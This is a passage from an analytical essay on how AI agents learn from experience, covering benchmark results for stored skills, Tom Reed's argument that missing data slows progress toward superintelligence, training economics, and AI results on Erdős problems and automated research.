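| AppWorld, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.7% | 97.3% | 91.8% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, GPT-6 Luna | 27.7% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33.9% | 45.3% | 35.8% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.3% | 56.8% | 49.9% |

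On EnterpriseOps-Gym, skills raised scores more than extra effort did for all three models, but on τ³ effort helped two of them more. GPT-6 Luna gained 26 points from maximum effort and 8.5 from skills on τ³, compared with 6 from effort and 10 from skills on EnterpriseOps-Gym. One possible reason is that an agent on τ³ can use extra effort to search the bank's knowledge base, while more thought is less useful to an agent that doesn't know how an office does things.

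Even at maximum effort, skills raised scores by 5 to 9 points on τ³ and by 8 to 11 points on EnterpriseOps-Gym.

The low-effort results also depend on a lot of earlier reasoning, because Opus 5.5 had already worked through the tasks at maximum effort. On τ³, the cheaper models used 7% to 45% fewer tokens per successful attempt with skills, but this excludes the tokens that Opus 5.5 and the skill-writing system used. A company can spread those extra tokens over many attempts only if it repeats the same task.

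### Recall, instruction and experience

In these tests, the cheaper models had no experience of their own to draw on and followed instructions based on a stronger model's work. Most of those instructions came from the same tasks the cheaper models were tested on, so the next question is how much the skills helped with other tasks.

| Tasks | Gain from skills, in points |
|---|---|
| τ³: Opus 5.5 succeeded all four times | 17.0 |
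| τ³: it succeeded one to three times | 5.0 |
| τ³: it never succeeded | 0.6 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym: it succeeded | 11.0 to 18.2 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym: it failed | 2.0 to 5.6 |
| AppWorld: a skill draws on its run of that very task | 5.9 to 22.2 |
| AppWorld: a skill draws only on other versions of the task | −1.4 to 2.1, and 9.0 in one case |

The 40 τ³ tasks that Opus 5.5 always solved account for about four fifths of the total gain on that benchmark. The AppWorld results are more surprising, because its tasks come in sets of three that differ only in their details. Skills that contained a general procedure should help with all three versions, but these mostly helped with the ones Opus 5.5 had solved in the traces they cite. Some versions may have left little room for improvement, since models usually do well on AppWorld even without skills.

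In one AppWorld set, two versions of the task needed opposite rules. One asked for songs that the user had "liked and downloaded", the other for songs "liked or downloaded". The system kept only one rule, and two of the combinations of model and effort level did worse with skills than without them.

This is still different from copying answers. A search of the EnterpriseOps-Gym skills for the hidden tests and their values found almost nothing. The τ³ skills do contain some specific facts, such as the names of certain tools. These names end in numbers an agent can't guess, so it would otherwise have to search the knowledge base for them. Chalef and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from the names rather than the procedures.

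The gains on office tasks that Opus 5.5 had failed may show that skills from one task can help with another. But agents with skills also had a longer prompt and an extra tool, so a better comparison would be with agents given an equally long set of irrelevant skills. In an earlier experiment, the company wrote skills from some EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks and tested them on 152 others. Only four combinations of model and effort level improved clearly, by about 4 to 5 points.

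The same paper includes one test of what a model can gain from its own attempts. Qwen3-8B, a small model, played 204 training games of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The system turned the model's successes into 22 skills, and the model then played 134 games in rooms that were not in the training games.

Its success rate depended heavily on which solved example each prompt included. When every prompt had the same example, which showed how to put an object somewhere, skills raised the rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the example matched the type of chore, skills raised the rate from 74.6% to 82.8%. One matching example per type of chore therefore helped about as much as the skills from 204 games.

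The skills helped most with what the shared example left out. Success at heating an object and putting it away rose from 4% to 65%, while success at chores that involved two objects did not improve. This is good evidence that stored experience can help in new games, at least when the chores are of a familiar type. But Zep's system wrote the skills, not Qwen3-8B, and if that system uses a stronger model, that model may have drawn better lessons from the games than Qwen3-8B could have.

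In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's own runs are a poor source of new knowledge because they contain only what it could already do. When their agent decides it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it searches the web and turns what it finds into a skill. The researchers then switched off web search and tested the skills on new questions in subjects such as law, history and mathematics.

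The skills raised accuracy by 5.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Methods that used only an agent's own runs changed accuracy by −1.4 to +2.4 points. Storing the raw web material helped much less than turning it into skills. On three subjects, the larger model scored 52.6% with nothing stored, 54.4% with the raw material and 58.9% with skills.

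Before its main training, the agent learned from 8,000 example runs by two larger models. Without any training, its skills hardly helped. The finished skills also helped other models. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points from skills written by the 8-billion-parameter model, so a stronger model can learn from a weaker one that has looked something up.

### No newcomers to compare with

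The eight students who played Twenty Questions are the only human learners in these studies, so the later studies don't show how people would improve on the same sequence of work. We can't tell whether the pooled gain of 8.6 points on τ³ is modest, because a bank trainee who read the same 31 skills might improve by more or by less. We also can't tell whether the 30 tasks that Opus 5.5 never solved are hard for everyone or whether a trainee would have learned to do them within a week.

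Most of the studies also measure performance only before and after the experience, so they can't show how many tasks a learner needs to reach a given score. Ye and colleagues do report a learning curve for philosophy questions. Their agent's score rose from 51.8% to 57.2% after 168 questions and had reached 59.6% halfway through three passes over the material. None of the methods based on the agent's own runs scored that high.

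## What follows where no data exist

The tests in the last section used work that comes in many similar cases, but forecasts of AI progress often depend on work with no past cases to learn from. One common forecast is that AI companies will soon automate their own research, and that the automated researchers will then quickly build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything. Whether they could do this from inside a data centre depends on how well a learner can do a task before anyone has data on it.

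In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that they could not. He is replying to forecasts such as *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI will surpass the best people at every cognitive task within a year of the full automation of coding. In an extreme version, which Reed takes from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or days. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but will come more slowly and by a different route.

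### Reed's argument

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and the same is true of AI.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Better sample efficiency can't make up for this, because for most of these tasks the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulation can't make up for it either.
5. So outside coding, superintelligence has to wait until companies have put AI to work throughout the economy and collected data there.

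Reed's evidence for the first premise is that AI skills are uneven and that each one takes a lot of work. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed says that if training on one task improved many others, AI companies should have demonstrated it by now. Like Patel's count of experts, this evidence shows how companies buy skills today, but a model might acquire some of them in another way. Reed admits that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks.

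The second premise is that people have written a great deal about running companies and negotiating but have rarely recorded the steps they took. For example, Reed says Claude can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He compares training on this kind of text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Coding is the exception, because a programmer's work consists of text and much of it is online. Reed guesses that without the internet, AI's current coding skills would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to produce, and he claims that for most tasks we live in that "no Internet" world.

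The third premise then looks like simple arithmetic, because a learner that gets a thousand times as much from each sample still gets nothing from zero samples.

Reed gives two reasons for the fourth. The first is that an AI practising in a simulation can't tell whether it is getting better at the real task, because it has only test scores to go by. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He cites SWE-bench, a set of software problems, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers' preferences become known only when they choose between real offers, so a simulator can't contain that information however intelligent it is. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board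 game. He spends weeks planning his strategy and finds his plans useless about five minutes after the other players start to move.

### From no records to no skill

The third premise holds only until the learner starts, because its attempts produce data. Sample efficiency determines how many attempts it needs. Suppose a new kind of work yields 50 cases a week. A learner that needs 10,000 cases will take nearly four years to master it, while one that needs 100 will take two weeks. Sample efficiency matters more for such work than for a task with a large archive, because nobody can make up for slow learning by buying more data.

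People's success at new things supports part of Reed's conclusion. The Wright brothers had no record of a successful powered flight to learn from, so they had to get information from the world. But they got much of it from a few weeks of wind tunnel tests, years before anyone put aeroplanes to use. A new task can therefore require contact with the world without requiring AI to be at work throughout the economy. Reed allows that an AI company could rebuild parts of the economy for itself, for example by opening factories and recording the workers, but he expects this to be slow and expensive. That seems right for factories, but much less so for small experiments like the Wright brothers' wind tunnel tests.

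How much data is missing also depends on how one describes the task. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most. But the companies have plenty of data on aerodynamics, motors and radio, and Reed thinks current AI could help people design better drones faster. He doubts only that an AI could do the whole job without advice from the front line or seeing its first prototypes crash, which human engineers would also find hard.

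The same is true of markets. Someone who opens a shop doesn't know what the neighbourhood will buy, and finds out by selling things. If Hayek was right, this limits how fast any learner can succeed, but it gives no reason to think an AI needs more market data than a person does. So Reed has a good argument that an AI can't master business without leaving the data centre. How long it would take after leaving depends on its sample efficiency.

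Reed considers the possibility that automated researchers could develop an excellent method of continual learning, which means learning on the job, and let AI pick up everything else once it is out in the world. He doubts it, because they would need a varied set of real problems, as evolution had, to find out which method was best. They do have some test problems, such as newly made games and old case files from companies, but nobody knows whether the method that does best on those would also do best at running a business. Still, a method can work well far outside the conditions that produced it. Byrnes points out that the same human brain design invented computers and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.

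Current systems give mixed evidence on how well AI learns during an attempt. GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few actions as people did. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which slightly older models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had not improved after 30 games of a complex board game, even though they could write down what they had learned after each one.

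### Opening a restaurant

Byrnes and Greenblatt had a similar disagreement in the exchange that led to the question about zero samples. Byrnes asked what would happen if an AI had to run a restaurant. He said that people who expect LLMs to become AGI would probably describe a research project. Developers, or other AIs, would train the model on a huge set of emails and files from people who had run restaurants successfully, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human restaurant owners start with what they know and work out the rest, without doing either of these things.

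Byrnes agreed that if such a project were always about as quick and cheap as human learning, its exact form would have little effect on how fast AI progresses, but he thought it would often be slower or more expensive.

Greenblatt accepted that the two approaches differ but expected the difference to have little effect on the speed of progress. He thought people would also benefit from building training data for themselves on hard tasks, and that they do too little of it. They would benefit even more if one person could learn a skill once and pass it to many copies, as an AI can. He thought a restaurant was easy enough that an AGI probably wouldn't need a simulator, though one might improve its performance enough to be worth building. He expected that as AIs get smarter, they will match people without special training wherever people manage without it.

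So they disagree mostly about future systems. Greenblatt's point about copies is a good reply when the lessons are general, such as how to plan a menu or schedule staff. If learning to run a restaurant takes 300 evenings, 300 copies in 300 restaurants could collect that experience in one evening. But they would all make the beginner's mistakes that same evening, and what one copy learned about lunch customers on its street would be little use to the others. Some lessons also take time, since no number of copies can find out in one evening whether customers will come back next month.

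Reed would object to the simulator. He adopts the blogger Scott Alexander's idea that real-world trials will eventually replace tests, and says that the only informative "RestaurantBench" would be an attempt to open and manage a real restaurant. He and Byrnes both think that missing data will hold back today's methods, but Reed expects a long period of deployment, while Byrnes expects someone to discover an algorithm that can work things out as people do, after which AI would improve very suddenly.

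### When inefficient training pays

A company doesn't need an efficient learner if it can use the trained system often enough. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train that person, because they would be old before they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI can do all that reading, and its developer can spread the cost over "billions of sessions".

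Suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model some skill. If customers use the skill a billion times, the training costs 10 cents per use. At a million uses it costs $100 per use, and at a thousand it costs $100,000, so hiring a person is almost certainly cheaper. Patel thinks the cost per use would be low for much white-collar work, because its common tasks are by definition done often. He takes the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue as evidence that such tasks are worth a great deal.

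This reasoning holds only if later uses resemble the training. It fails for a task needed only once, and for work that changes faster than developers can retrain the model, such as claims in the first weeks of a new tax law. It also doesn't apply where training data don't exist, because there is then no skill whose training cost could be spread over many uses. Patel accepts that some jobs bring daily problems that are far from anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

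According to Patel, AI companies plan to deal with these jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the sample-efficiency problem. That plan requires AI to do research, which has no finished example to copy. The best evidence so far that AI can succeed at such work comes from mathematics, but some of the evidence against it comes from AI research itself.

### Open problems in mathematics

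The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Some are famous, but the mathematician Terence Tao warned in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it. In January 2026, a public database showed that 1–2% of AI attempts at Erdős problems had succeeded, mostly on the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026).

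Those figures are weak evidence of how AI performs on hard problems. To test this, the research organisation Epoch AI had Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, choose 68 of them that he thought especially difficult and interesting. All were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI describes the test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

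Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Including the main run, the total came to five problems at a cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

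Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems that was still open. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. The average cost per solved problem was about $10,000 in the main run and $44,000 over all attempts, so extra spending produced more solutions but at a higher average cost.

Because the problems and budgets were fixed in advance, we know about the failures too. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give this as a main reason for the benchmark, since AI companies announce successes without saying how many problems they tried. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Seventeen is a much larger share than Astra's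 two, but it doesn't give a success rate for any one system on a known budget.

People had tried and failed to solve most of these problems, so they aren't zero-sample tasks in the strict sense. Astra had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and many of the problems have a long history of partial results, but it had no complete solution to copy. Its success also seems to be more than one lucky find, because Adamczewski and Bloom judge, after a first look, that its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments.

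A much more famous problem was solved in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, by working with Claude. One day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in International Business Times, reports that Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach, so the proof was the joint work of a person and an AI.

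### Why a cheap check matters

Alpöge said he was publishing the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Other people could still be sure within a day that it was right. Few fields other than mathematics allow people to confirm a discovery so quickly, or before they understand it.

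With a reliable check, a system can fail as often as its budget allows. Suppose it solves a type of problem in 3% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, it will produce about three correct answers, and a perfect checker will accept only those. A checker that also accepts 5% of the wrong answers will let about five of them through, so most of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Training the system on the accepted answers would then teach it more mistakes than solutions. Reed fears this outcome for an AI that improves itself against imperfect tests.

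Mathematics avoids most of the obstacles in Reed's argument. A model can practise on any number of problems, because a program can check whether each proof works. The model doesn't need a simulation of the world, and customers' preferences don't affect whether a proof is valid. So success in mathematics refutes the general claim that AI can't do what nobody has done before, but it gives little reason to expect the same success with restaurants, where each attempt takes months and costs money. Mathematics belongs with coding, which Reed already treats as an exception.

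Even in mathematics, the check covers only part of the work. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on an earlier set of Lean proofs, notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters. Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. One AI-generated disproof of a famous Erdős conjecture filled 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Bloom also chose the problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the benchmark tests solving problems rather than finding them, and that finding them is the harder part in much of mathematics.

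### Research that no program can grade

Reed assumes that AI will automate AI research and disputes what would follow. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI can do such research at all when no program can score the result. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

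They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' early ones. But the agents dropped the ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after small tests on invented or hand-picked data, and then wrote up negative results. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

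The agents could ask an AI reviewer for comments. It found many of the faults that the authors later found, and it never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started again with a new approach. That response would not work with the proof checker in Epoch AI's benchmark, which accepts only a proof or disproof of the exact statement.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The human authors had also spent months on their papers and used far more computing, so the comparison was not on equal terms. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software,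 the model used up its $3,000 in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes. Neither model is as recent as Astra, which was the only one of five models to solve any of Bloom's problems in the main run.

An AI reviewer that could reliably recognise good research would let developers train models on research much as they now train them on proofs. The reviewer in this study was right to reject the drafts, but both final papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.
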